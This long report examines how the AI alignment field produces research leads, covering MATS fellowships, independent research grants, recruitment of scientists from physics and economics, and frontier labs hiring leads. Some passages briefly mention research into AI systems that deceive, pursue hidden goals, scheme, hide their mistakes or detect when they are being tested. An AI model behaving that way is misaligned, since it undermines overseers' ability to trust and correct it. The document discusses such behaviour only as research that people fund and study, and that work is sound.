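Organisations told MATS Research in 2025 that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20 of 100 fellows can direct their own research and the other 80 need a good supervisor. With weekly mentoring, 18 of the 20 and 60 of the 80 finish with a strong poster. An employer who hires a fellow with a strong poster then has a 23% chance (18 in 78) of getting an independent researcher, compared with 20% for a fellow picked at random.

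Now suppose that the same 100 people spend most of a year on a second project, which they choose and run mostly alone. This time 14 of the 20 independent researchers succeed, but only 16 of the other 80, so independent researchers produce 14 of the 30 strong second projects, or 47%. Employers therefore learn more from a longer programme only if the mentor steps back. If mentors gave weekly instructions all year, fellows might write better papers, but employers would still not know how the fellows would do without them.

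Fellows also have a reason to avoid testing their own judgment. They need a job soon, and a finished paper on a mentor's safe idea looks better to an employer than a failed attempt at something new. A programme that wants to find future leads would have to guarantee fellows funding before it knew whether their risky projects had worked.

Some of the organisations wanted shorter programmes and suggested four-week trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates. Such a trial could show whether someone works well within a particular team, which is useful for hiring Iterators, but it would be even worse than a fellowship at identifying people who can choose a research direction.

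### Data that would show whether a programme makes leads

A programme would first need to count leads directly. It could ask every alumnus, three, five and ten years after the programme, whose idea their current project was, whether they can stop it, and how many people work on it under them. Job titles don't provide this information, and surveys that only successful alumni fill in don't provide it for everyone.

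It would also need to follow applicants who narrowly missed a place, such as those on MATS's waiting list. For summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more applicants on that list (MATS, 2026). Those who never got a place may not be much weaker than the fellows, since application details explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Some will have joined other programmes, so the comparison would measure what MATS adds beyond the alternatives, which is what a funder wants to know.

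One cohort would be too small for a reliable comparison. If 10% of fellows and 5% of the waiting list became leads within five years, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.9 percentage points with 120 fellows and 63 people on the waiting list, so chance could easily produce or hide a five-point gap. Four cohorts of the same size would halve the standard error, which would be enough to distinguish a five-point gap from chance. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so it could assemble four in well under two years, but the outcomes would take another five years to observe.

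Better ratings during the programme would give an earlier hint of who could lead research. Mentors currently rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but not on the ability to choose a research direction. Adding a score for independence may not be enough, because between 60% and 70% of the variation in the existing ratings comes from a single overall impression, so mentors who like a fellow tend to score everything highly. It would be more informative to have fellows in the extension propose their next project in writing before discussing it with anyone, and to have researchers who don't know them judge the proposals and, later, the results.

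MATS could get the cleanest evidence by drawing names at random when reviewers can't decide between applicants for a place on the extension or the Anchor track, then following everyone in the draw. Winners and losers would initially differ only by chance, so any lasting gap in how many became leads could be attributed to the extra time, money and support.

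## Do independent researchers on grants become leads?

Some newcomers work on grants without an assigned mentor. They apply for funding, work for some months and then apply for more. From the first week they have to decide what is worth working on, a decision that most fellowships leave largely to the mentor. Neel Nanda worked this way for a while before he joined Google DeepMind, and several other well-known people in alignment also started this way.

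### Who pays, and for how long

For years the Long-Term Future Fund was the main source of these grants. Its part-time managers were mostly researchers or people who ran organisations. According to EA Funds, which housed it, the fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. The average grant was about $42,000, though many of them paid for things other than alignment research.

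Grants to individuals typically lasted three months to a year. *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists $14,125 for three months to someone building an interpretability tool, and $90,000 for six months to a researcher with a strong record. The fund accepted 54% of applications that round, excluding those it rejected at first sight. Newcomers who wanted to try alignment research could often get about six months of funding at 70% of what they would earn in industry.

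Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a much larger foundation, has made some short grants to individuals too, but it also calls for proposals on topics it has chosen. The website Manifund gives experts, called regrantors, budgets to fund projects they like.

A grant mostly pays for the researcher's time, but computing can cost as much as their pay. In early 2026 the founder of Coordinal Research, a start-up that was trying to automate safety research, spent about $30,000 in a month running his system on one benchmark. An independent researcher also has no manager and may have no colleague who can recommend them for a job, and employers told MATS in 2025 that they relied on such recommendations more than on anything else.

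References also matter for getting the grant. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, writes in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) that applicants to the fund usually needed a reference from someone its managers trusted, public writing that showed they understood the alignment problem, or, in rare cases, an application that showed this by itself. He guessed that most people who could clearly explain the field's main problems and how they would solve them got funded.

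### Wentworth, Byrnes, Bloom and Shimi

Wentworth quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018 and got his first grant about a year later. By 2021 he was earning about $90,000 a year and setting his own agenda. He was studying whether AI models learn much the same concepts about the world as people do. If they do, it may be easier to make a model aim at what people mean. He received $35,000 for this in the spring of 2021, and four of the fund's six managers gave his application the highest possible score. That December, two years after his first grant, the fund arranged another $50,000 for him and paid $45,000 for someone to spend nine months as his apprentice. The managers knew little about the apprentice and made the grant mainly because of their confidence in Wentworth.

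Steven Byrnes, a physicist in Boston, began writing about AI safety as a hobby in 2019. He started looking for funding in June 2020. The Long-Term Future Fund rejected his application but told him what was missing. Other funders saw the application, and a few months later he had a grant to work full-time for a year. The Astera Institute, a Californian foundation, has supported him since August 2022. He studies the safety of a future AI that would learn the way the human brain does. *My AGI safety research*, from the end of 2025, describes two rough plans for aligning such a system, both of which he thought had severe problems. He has started an agenda and stuck to it, but he describes collaborators and a coworker, not a team whose work he directs, so he is not a research lead in the sense used here.

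Joseph Bloom became a lead after changing the research agenda he was first funded to pursue. He had proposed to study the inner workings of decision transformers, models that learn to choose actions from records of past behaviour. In an update on his Manifund project, he wrote that this had gone more slowly than he expected and that other people's progress had made some of it redundant. After talking to other researchers and his funders, he moved to sparse autoencoders, then a popular topic. He later co-founded Decode Research, which builds tools for such work, before joining the AI Security Institute. He had also been a MATS fellow under Nanda, so the grant only partly explains how he became a lead.

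Adam Shimi was an independent researcher before he ran Refine. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grants include $60,000 for him to spend a year moving from theoretical computer science into alignment. Adam Gleave, the manager who assessed the application, set a high bar for long-term independent research because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. He made an exception because Shimi had a PhD, spoke with Evan Hubinger for about an hour a week and wanted a job at an organisation eventually. A year later, Shimi had a job at Conjecture.

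"Independent" is a little misleading for these four. Shimi had support from Hubinger, Bloom had support from his funders and Nanda, and Byrnes has had institutional support for most of his full-time career. Wentworth came closest to working alone, but he published nearly everything on a forum where other researchers could argue with him.

### Four years without an agenda

rmoehn (2020), in *I'm leaving AI alignment*, describes an attempt that failed. He had a bachelor's degree in computer science and lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, far from other alignment researchers. Between January 2019 and January 2020 Paul Christiano funded him for nine months. He settled on $5,000 a month, from which he had to pay his own social insurance. He wrote up 23 possible projects, chose one and ran experiments.

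The results were not good enough to persuade Christiano to continue, and two funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund, rejected him. AI Safety Camp picked his proposal for one of its 2020 teams, so other people would have worked on his idea, but he couldn't raise the money to take part. He left the field that March.

He blamed only himself. He thought he should have learned the basics of machine learning before trying to produce results, and that he had kept switching areas and starting from scratch. He also had too few relationships with people who could vouch for him. He missed knowing whether his work was any good. He wrote that software either works or doesn't, while research always left him in doubt.

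A good supervisor would probably have caught the first two mistakes within weeks. He still might not have become a lead, and his funders may have been right to stop. But a grant gave him no easy way to find out what he was doing wrong.

### How often it works

We can't tell how common either outcome is from four people who stayed in the field and one who left. The best available check is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, in which Sempere (2021) looked up the outcomes of 23 grants at least two years after the fund made them.

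| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. Sempere himself puts the success rate at 30% to 40%. If all six unknown cases had gone well, 17 of the 23, or 74%, would have met expectations. He relied on short web searches, and when he followed up with some of the grantees with no apparent output, he found that their work was unpublished or hard to find.

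These figures are weak evidence on whether grantees become leads. The grants paid for a YouTube channel and a community centre in Moscow as well as for research, and a researcher could meet expectations without directing anybody. Sempere found that people who had already done the kind of work they applied for did much better. He thought this suggested a pattern in which people work for free, show that they can do it and get paid later. Wentworth lived for about a year without a grant, and Byrnes wrote in his spare time while he had a job and children. Anyone who can do neither has a much harder time getting started.

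Public writing may be a good way to spot such people early. In *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a 2019 discussion of the fund's grants, a commenter named the five people they would most like to fund based on their posts and comments online. The five included Wentworth, Byrnes and Hubinger, who now leads a team at Anthropic. These were very good picks, but they came from one person, and people rarely go back to quote bad guesses.

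### Freedom and its price

Wentworth argues for this route because nobody understands alignment well enough to be sure that the existing agendas address the right questions. The field therefore needs people who aren't committed to those agendas, and employees usually are. Byrnes's work is a good example, since few employers would have hired him to do it. Most alignment research concerns language models, but he thinks a different kind of AI will turn out to be the dangerous one. His work may be of little use if he is wrong, but a field that isn't certain should want a few people working on the possibility that he is right.

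Independent research is also useful practice, because researchers find out whether their own projects work, at least when experiments can settle the question. A fellow who carries out a mentor's project may never learn whether her own would have worked.

When the same fund gave Tegan McCaslin, who worked on AI forecasting, a third grant for independent research, one of its managers listed the usual dangers of working independently. The manager's greatest concern was that the research drifts away from what the field needs. Independent researchers also get little feedback on their projects or skills, and good work can go unread because no organisation circulates it. The manager thought McCaslin had avoided the first danger and advised her to share unfinished work more widely. Byrnes does this, and in 2025 a coworker found a critical mistake in one of his drafts that made him rethink and rewrite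 it. But he had spent years building up readers willing to check his drafts closely, and a newcomer's draft may get no reply.

Short grants make it harder for independent researchers to become leads. Suppose a new agenda takes three years to show whether it is any good, and a researcher has an 80% chance of getting each renewal. With six-month grants she needs five renewals and has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of getting them all. With one-year grants she needs two and has a 64% chance. Short grants also require her to show progress every few months, which favours questions with quick answers. The founder of Coordinal, who got small grants as well as a larger investment, concluded that a grant too small for the work can do more harm than good, because it keeps a person going without letting them do the work properly.

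Hubinger, a guest manager in the spring of 2021, wanted to give researchers who had already done good work "a sort of tenure" so that they could follow ideas their funders found unconvincing. This approach helped Wentworth, whose grant Hubinger would have supported even if the project had not excited him, but it can't help researchers who haven't yet done good work.

### Plenty of applicants, too many agendas

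In 2024, funders of independent researchers told MATS that they had plenty of talented applicants. They would have preferred fewer speculative new agendas and more proposals on a fairly small number of promising existing directions, such as the topics in Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals or MATS mentors' agendas.

Grantees have good reasons to work on existing research directions. Funders can judge a proposal on a familiar topic more easily, established researchers can tell the grantee when the work is going wrong, and the grantee is more likely to find an employer afterwards. Bloom's career fits this pattern. One reader of MATS's findings objected that the hundredth person on a topic adds less than the tenth. A MATS staff member replied that most agendas could absorb more than a hundred people if there were enough managers. An independent researcher who can design her own follow-up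 experiments needs less managing, so she could contribute even where managers are scarce.

A grantee who works on somebody else's agenda gives up the main advantage of being independent. She gets less practice at choosing a direction, the scarce skill that this route is supposed to develop, and she could do the same work at a lab or a non-profit with colleagues and far more computing power. Funders who want to help existing agendas might do better to pay the leads of those agendas to hire people, if the leads have time to supervise them.

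The preference moves the risk of a new agenda to the researcher, who has to develop the idea unpaid until it no longer looks speculative. It probably doesn't stop new agendas altogether, but MATS's interviews can't show how many good ideas are abandoned during this unpaid work, because the people who had them never applied.

### Money moves towards organisations

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026. Caleb Parikh, who led it, explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that many other grantmakers had arrived since 2017 and that he and his colleagues wanted to do other things. He also found that some of the grants that most excited him, including grants to individuals, were legally complex and took a disproportionate amount of time. Legal concerns had already come up in 2021, when the fund referred Wentworth's $50,000 grant to a private donor because a charity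 might not have been allowed to fund such open-ended research.

About a quarter of the remaining money, $0.9 million, went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. It accepts applications from individuals at any time and expects most grants to be under $150,000. But EA Funds argues that the field already has many ways to develop people but too few organisations that can employ them, so it wants the new fund to help founders get started. Much of the rest will go through Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders share the work of judging projects. Individuals can apply there too, and its first round was due to give out $15 million to $25 million.

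Manifund's money already goes mostly to organisations and small projects. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants worth $2.0 million between the spring of 2025 and the summer of 2026. About three-quarters were for $10,000 or less, which might pay an independent researcher for two months. The largest went to groups such as Forethought, which studies the transition to very advanced AI and received $365,000. Marius Hobbhahn planned to fund individuals who study scheming and made them some small grants, but in December 2025 he gave about half of his remaining budget to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong.

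Governments have begun to give grants as well. The UK AI Security Institute set up the Alignment Project in July 2025 with partners from several countries. The project has made its first 60 awards and has £27 million in total, roughly as much as the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in nine years.

An independent researcher with a new idea may now be advised to found an organisation. Coordinal's founder did so, then went through two splits with co-founders and spent much of his time on applications and administration. He wound the company down in 2026 after Coefficient Giving declined to fund it, citing too little research experience. He later thought he might have done better with a personal grant and a loose tie to an existing group, without starting a company.

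## Can senior researchers be brought in from other fields?

Many scientists outside alignment have the research experience that Coordinal's founder lacked. A physicist who has run a laboratory for ten years has learned to drop failing projects, coach doctoral students and answer for their results. If she could learn enough about AI in a year or two, the field would gain a research lead much sooner than by training a newcomer.

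The earlier model of how leads multiply gave growth of 14% a year under its starting assumptions. If one more lead arrives from another discipline each year for every 20 in the field, growth rises to about 17%, almost as high as it would be if newcomers became leads in three years instead of five.

Skill at supervising people and running a group probably transfers best, because it depends less on the subject. MATS found in 2024 that organisations often hired Amplifiers with little exposure to AI safety, while Iterators from outside could need six months or more of retraining. Skill at choosing problems is less certain to transfer. If Kahneman and Klein are right that good intuition comes from patterns learned in one environment, a physicist may keep her habit of checking for boring explanations but lose her hunches. Adam Shai, an experimental neuroscientist, described such a loss to Ramya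 Mahalingam in *Understanding intelligence* (2025). After more than a decade in academia, he thought he had some grasp of how intelligence works, but when he looked into the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, his intuition seemed completely wrong.

A newcomer also needs to know how current models work and to form a view of how AI could cause serious harm and what research might prevent it. She can learn about models from papers and experiments, but MATS believes that learning to reason about the risk takes much longer, so it concluded that hiring Connectors from outside was nearly impossible.

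### Wentworth's case for physicists

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), independent researcher John Wentworth argues for recruiting outsiders. He thinks most alignment researchers work on easy problems that have little to do with whether humanity survives advanced AI. In his account, a newcomer who takes on a hard problem soon sees she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. One who picks an easy problem gets small results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. Over time the field fills with people working on easy problems.

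Wentworth mostly blames recruitment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its members' time and money. The clubs attracted fairly typical science undergraduates, and he thinks the hard problems need roughly the skill of a physics postdoc. He doesn't insist on a PhD, and has only an undergraduate degree himself. He favors physicists mainly because they know many mathematical tools. Someone who notices that an alignment problem resembles a problem in another subject can try the tools that worked there. He has tried training people who lack this background, and thinks nothing replaces years of technical study. He would also keep the physicists in a mostly separate community, so that the existing field doesn't draw them towards easy problems.

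His evidence is his impression of people he has met, including attendees of ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. Most of them seemed to him to see ways into the hard problems. But people at such a conference have already chosen the subject, while a recruiter would be approaching physicists who haven't. A French organiser who had tried to recruit mathematics olympiad medallists and students from an elite Paris college replied that those who later did well were motivated but often not top of their class. He acknowledged that the group may have been too young for a fair test, and a colleague added that they hadn't tried recruiting PhD students.

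Paul Christiano, one of MATS's examples of a Connector, came from another field. Scott Aaronson, who taught him at MIT, writes in *OpenAI!* that Christiano worked part-time on AI safety during his PhD in quantum computing, then left quantum computing and helped start OpenAI's safety group. He brought ideas from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, into alignment. He used tools from another field, as Wentworth recommends, but he had also thought about safety for years before he moved, as MATS would expect.

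### People who changed field

Daniel Murfet was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who worked on algebraic geometry and mathematical logic before turning to statistical learning theory. When Timaeus launched in October 2023, *Announcing Timaeus* credited him with establishing its research agenda, although he still had his university post. He left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, according to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*. He therefore had more than a year to see whether the agenda was making progress before he gave up his job.

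The publications listed in ML Anthology's *Murfet, Daniel* include a 2025 journal article and papers at a leading conference in 2025 and 2026, all three written with colleagues from Timaeus. One tracks how parts of a language model specialise during training. Murfet is the last author on all three, a position that usually goes to the supervisor. This is good evidence that a mathematician can lead experimental work on language models, at least with colleagues who know the models well. It is not yet known whether his theory will make AI systems safer.

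Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, who founded the research organisation Simplex, moved into alignment earlier in their careers. Shai was a postdoc who trained rats to perform tasks and recorded their brain activity. Riechers was a theoretical physicist who studied the limits of prediction. Both were startled by how well language models worked, and they teamed up to try the smallest experiment they could think of.

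Shai and Riechers used computational mechanics, a branch of physics concerned with which features of the past help to predict the future. The theory implies that a system that predicts well must keep track of its beliefs about what could come next, and that these beliefs, plotted as points, should form a particular shape. For one simple kind of sequence, the shape looks like a Sierpinski triangle, a triangle made of ever smaller triangles. Shai and Riechers trained a transformer on simple sequences and found the predicted shape inside it. This was a toy system, but researchers from outside the field had predicted part of a model's internal structure and then checked the prediction.

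Simplex was new when Daniel Filan interviewed them for *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (2024). According to its advert *Research Scientist*, it now leads the safety work in a programme of the Astera Institute, the foundation that also supports Steven Byrnes. Simplex is trying to bring in more people by the same route. Its advert *Senior Research Scientist* is for people with an original body of work in a quantitative field such as physics, mathematics or neuroscience. The hire will direct junior researchers and help decide what Simplex works on next. This is one of the few adverts for a research lead that are open to people from outside AI.

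Yoshua Bengio had much less to learn. He is a professor in Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, the approach behind today's models, so he mainly changed his view of the risk. After a talk on his alignment research programme in December 2023, he advertised for researchers to join him, including a postdoc with a strong mathematical background. In 2025 he founded the non-profit LawZero to build a system called Scientist AI.

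The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes LawZero's design, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive people or pursue hidden goals. A professor with Bengio's reputation can recruit for a new agenda within months, but very few people have that reputation, and his move is little evidence of how a chemist or an economist would manage.

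### People who lent time or a name

Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing at the University of Texas at Austin, began a year's leave at OpenAI in June 2022. He worked mostly from home in Texas and kept 30% of his time for his quantum centre, students and postdocs. He planned to keep doing complexity theory and apply it to AI, so he didn't need to write code. He had started out in AI as a PhD student, but he arrived with no project and a stack of safety papers to read. After a week of meetings he had three possible topics: learning in environments where one mistake can be fatal, defining what counts as an explanation of a model's output, and finding ways for a weak agent to check a stronger one.

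His best-known work at OpenAI was instead a watermark, a hidden statistical signal in a chatbot's text that lets software recognise the text later. He stayed for two years instead of one, and in *Openness on OpenAI* he wrote that he should spend his last months there doing his best for safety, for example by helping to get the watermark deployed. OpenAI never deployed it, partly because it feared losing customers, as Aaronson explained in the comments on *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*. Google DeepMind has deployed something very similar.

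The French organiser counted Aaronson as a failed test of Wentworth's idea because he had applied familiar techniques to a convenient problem. That seems partly fair, since a watermark helps people spot AI-written text but does not change what a model will do. But it also seems too early to call the test a failure. In 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $1.65 million over three years for research led by Aaronson at his university, according to Good Ventures, a foundation that works with it. He already had two PhD students and several undergraduates working on alignment theory, and he was looking for postdocs. He had become a research lead in alignment about three years after he first spent time on it, while still applying for grants in quantum computing.

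Other scientists mainly give advice and lend their names. The UK AI Security Institute lists the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, the psychologist Marcelo Mattar and Zico Kolter, who heads a machine learning department, among the expert advisers to its Alignment Project. Bengio is also an adviser, and the fund supports his own non-profit. Advising a fund takes far less time than leading a project, so advisers shouldn't be counted as new leads.

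A well-known researcher can still attract other people to the field. When Aaronson joined OpenAI, one reader of *Scott Aaronson is joining OpenAI to work on AI safety* thought his move would persuade researchers, funders and policymakers that the problem was legitimate. Aaronson acknowledged the suspicion that OpenAI only wanted him so that it could point to him. He wrote that he couldn't disprove it and that people would have to judge him by his work.

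### The Alignment Project

Some funders have tried to attract established academics in larger numbers. OpenAI offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to university labs, non-profits and individuals. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, applicants needed no experience in alignment, and the company was looking for people new to the field.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has a similar aim. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* invites researchers from many fields "who may have never considered this topic before". Applicants to the first round had six weeks in the summer of 2025 to submit a short proposal and up to five pieces of relevant past work. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor who knew the field.

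More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, fewer than one in thirteen. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000, for a total of £27 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the area, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in the previous year. By that estimate, the British fund awarded about three times as much in one round.

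Some of the money went to people from other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and information shape people's choices. They will apply the same mathematics to AI systems, including to the question of what a system should remember or forget about its users. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will test a training method that follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what a model will be like after training. The Toulouse School of Economics announced in *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) that the economists Smolin and Piotr Dworczak had won a grant to study trust between people and AI.

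This is close to what Wentworth wanted, since these researchers bring tools that few alignment researchers have. But a professor can do such a project without leaving her discipline, and return to her old topics when the funding ends. Suppose that newcomers to alignment lead half of the 60 projects and that a third of those newcomers stay. The field would gain ten leads for £27 million, or £2.7 million each, though the money also pays for the research.

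Grants to established machine learning groups also create supervised jobs. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen will use its grant, held by three principal investigators (heads of research groups), to pay five researchers full-time for two years. The researchers will study whether models can tell when they are being tested.

Few results have come out so far. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which the project partly funded, appeared in September. It adds to an existing agenda by examining a technique that OpenAI and Anthropic had both written about that spring. The researchers used AI to help with ideas and to run experiments under their supervision. If that works well, a newcomer from physics or economics may need less practical knowledge of building and training models than she would have a few years ago.

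The institute first said that a second round would open in the summer of 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. An economist who has spent two years learning about alignment might therefore find no obvious funder for their next project.

Smaller schemes, such as the PIBBSS fellowship, introduce people from other disciplines to the subject. In November 2025 Murfet and two colleagues ran a programme on the mathematics of AI safety at the University of Sydney, because many mathematicians wanted to contribute but had no clear way to start. It included a question-and-answer session with a researcher from the UK AI Security Institute. Such programmes can introduce senior people to the field, but none lasts long enough to show who will go on to lead research.

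### Three million consultants

In *How much technical talent is there?* (2026), Schons, Bermejo and colleagues estimated how many capable machine learning researchers work at firms that sell advice on machine learning. They screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403, which together have about 3.27 million employees. They then used keyword filters and language models to judge employees' LinkedIn profiles. Their central estimate was 1,121 capable researchers, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165.

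| Staff at the firm | Firms | Estimated researchers | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 284 | 166 | 28–420 |
| 100–999 | 76 | 398 | 134–823 |
| 1,000–9,999 | 23 | 154 | 32–446 |
| 10,000 or more | 20 | 401 | 57–1,474 |

The intervals are wide because these people are rare. On hand-rated CVs, the method correctly identified 79% of the researchers and wrongly picked about 7% of everyone else. Among 3.27 million employees, a 7% error rate would produce more than 200,000 false matches. Schons and colleagues corrected for this with a statistical model, but the result depends heavily on how common they assumed researchers to be. With the assumptions they used for consultancies, the model estimated that only nine of Anthropic's 2,000 employees were machine learning researchers. About half of the estimated researchers work at firms with fewer than 1,000 staff, where a funder could check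 the estimates by talking to people.

The researchers also tested some firms directly. They approached 97 companies, more than half from outside the list of 403. Twenty applied, and eight did a three-day trial in the summer of 2025. The task was to extend an existing program with a method that removes knowledge from a model in stages, then write up the results. Three firms scored above 90%, two earned a conditional recommendation and three failed. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, then leading AI models, tried the task eight times each and never scored above 40%. AI agents have improved a lot since, so consultants probably have a smaller advantage now.

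The trial couldn't have found research leads, because Schons and colleagues chose the question and the method for the firms. They did learn in conversation that even highly competent firms wanted an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the direction and define success. The study therefore found able contributors, who would increase the need for leads if they joined the field. At seven people per lead, 1,121 consultants would need about 160 leads.

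### What a senior scientist gives up

Money is an obstacle for some people and not for others. Two firms in the trial worked for free, and the rest charged between $45 and $350 an hour. At the top rate, one consultant would cost $700,000 for a 2,000-hour year, which is more than the average Alignment Project grant. The project also pays monthly in arrears, normally after a progress report, which is harder for a small organisation that a scientist has just founded than for a university. But Aaronson told readers of his blog that money wasn't the main thing for him. He wanted a technical question that he could answer and on which he had an unusual angle. Murfet gave up a tenured post, and a young non-profit can't easily make up for that security with a higher salary.

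Scientists also lose standing when they change field, because much of their reputation doesn't carry over. In *Switching to AI Safety* (2024), Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher, recalls someone arguing that he had reason to stay in robotics because research rewards specialisation. The argument made him hesitate, but he switched anyway, partly out of curiosity and partly because he thought he could risk failing.

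The way alignment researchers work makes this loss larger. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world apart from universities. A physicist who joins them may publish on forums that her old department ignores, which makes it harder to go back. Wentworth's separate community for physicists might protect their ideas but would do little to make returning easier. Aaronson had known about the AI risk community since 2005 but kept his distance for most of the next 15 years. He thinks the best time to take up a fringe topic is when a scientist can see how it will become mainstream. If other senior scientists think the same way, more of them should be willing to move now, and the 800 applications to the Alignment Project suggest that many are at least curious.

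The last obstacle is that employers rely on recommendations from trusted colleagues, which an outsider is unlikely to have. A PhD student in field theory who replied to Wentworth's post had followed alignment for years, but could think of no way in except applying to MATS. One proposed solution is to approach people directly. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* describes an event whose organisers used competition results to pick the best debaters of the past decade, invited them to two days of talks and then helped the interested ones apply for jobs. The proposal raises the question of whether this would work for mathematicians and physicists, whose publications are just as easy to look up.

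So far, outsiders have tended to arrive through personal contact. Murfet had worked with Timaeus for more than a year before he joined its staff. Aaronson joined OpenAI because Jan Leike, who worked on alignment there, happened to read a discussion on his blog and wrote to ask whether he was serious. Leike would probably never have contacted an equally accomplished chemist who had no blog.

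## Do frontier labs draw research leads away from other employers?

Recruiting someone from another field, such as physics, and waiting for them to learn alignment is slow. An employer that needs a research lead this year may do better to hire one from another alignment organisation, but that leaves the other organisation with a vacancy. Frontier labs have the strongest reason to hire this way. Ryan Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year, and a team growing that fast needs new leads long before most of its juniors are ready to lead.

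### Who has moved

Evan Hubinger moved from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Anthropic, where he led alignment science by September 2026 (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Alex Turner left a university postdoc for Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda joined it after working as an independent researcher.

Labs have also hired from the field's largest funder, Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky co-founded it and helped run it until July 2023. He then left for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, where Open Philanthropy expected him to continue his work on AI risk. He later joined Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he eventually led a team that investigated how large and how dangerous the effects of AI might be, and left for Anthropic in November 2025. According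 to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*, he works on Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should behave. Neither man ran experiments at Open Philanthropy, but both had guided other people's research.

Of the eight researchers MATS names as model Connectors and Iterators, five (Hubinger, Turner, Nanda, Ethan Perez and Chris Olah) were at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. This gives only a rough idea of where well-known leads work, because MATS picked the eight as illustrations. It also doesn't show where the five would have worked if the labs hadn't hired them.

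### The alumni data

Group figures are better evidence than a handful of careers, and MATS has some from its 2025 alumni survey. The survey breaks down the outcomes of 106 respondents by cohort, and the share listed under "frontier lab" ranges from 50% to 100%. Converting these percentages to headcounts gives about 86 of the 106 respondents, or 81%.

That share is very high, and it is almost certainly wrong as a count of people with jobs at labs. The same table lists about 101 of the 106 at an AI safety organisation, so at least 81 people must appear in both columns. Some overlap makes sense, because a safety team at Anthropic could count as both. But the table also lists all 18 respondents from the newest group under "frontier lab", and they had barely finished the programme, if at all, when MATS sent out the survey. The column probably counts something looser than a current job.

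Even a correct figure would be weak evidence about research leads, since it would include everyone from new engineers to heads of teams, as well as people who no longer work on safety. In a 2024 survey, three MATS alumni said they worked on AI capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, though one also worked on alignment.

A better method would start from papers, because most list their authors' employers and the last author is usually the supervisor. Silva and Oduro found 34 safety papers from 2020, and someone could look up where each paper's last author worked then and works now. This would miss leads who publish only online, but it would take only a few days and would include people who moved in either direction or left the field.

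### Why labs attract leads

Pay is the most obvious reason to move to a frontier lab. When Carlsmith announced his move, one reader outside Anthropic estimated that it was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year. The same reader found that the fifth-highest-paid person in Open Philanthropy's public filing had earned about $184,000 in 2023, although the filing covers only part of the organisation. Wentworth was earning about $90,000 on grants in 2021. Even if the $550,000 estimate is a third too high, the gap is large.

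People who care about AI risk often want money partly to give it away, and Anthropic makes this more attractive by matching employees' donations. According to one employee, the company matches donations from relatively early staff three to one, on up to half of their stock. An early employee with $1 million in stock could donate $500,000 of it, and charities would receive $2 million. Later staff get a one-to-one match on up to a quarter of their stock. Carlsmith also mentioned the freedom that money brings, including the chance to pay for his own projects later.

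Labs can also spend far more on computing. MATS gave each fellow in the summer of 2026 a computing budget of $12,000 for 12 weeks, while the founder of Coordinal Research once spent about $30,000 in a month on a single benchmark. A lead at a lab doesn't have to raise that money from donors, and she can supervise people in the hours she would have spent on grant applications.

For some research, access to a lab's models and staff matters more than money. In the invented project about AI agents that hide their mistakes, the lead needed versions of a model from before and after approval training, so her team had to find a developer who had released both. At a lab, she could have trained both versions herself, changed one thing at a time and tested the result on an unreleased model. If the fix worked, she could have directly asked the people who train the next model to use it.

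Carlsmith's reasons were partly of this kind. He had written about AI companies from a distance for years, including a long series of essays on how to solve alignment. He wanted to work alongside the people most likely to carry out his ideas and learn what those ideas would look like in practice. He was not sure that Anthropic was the best place for him, but he expected to learn a lot there even if he didn't stay.

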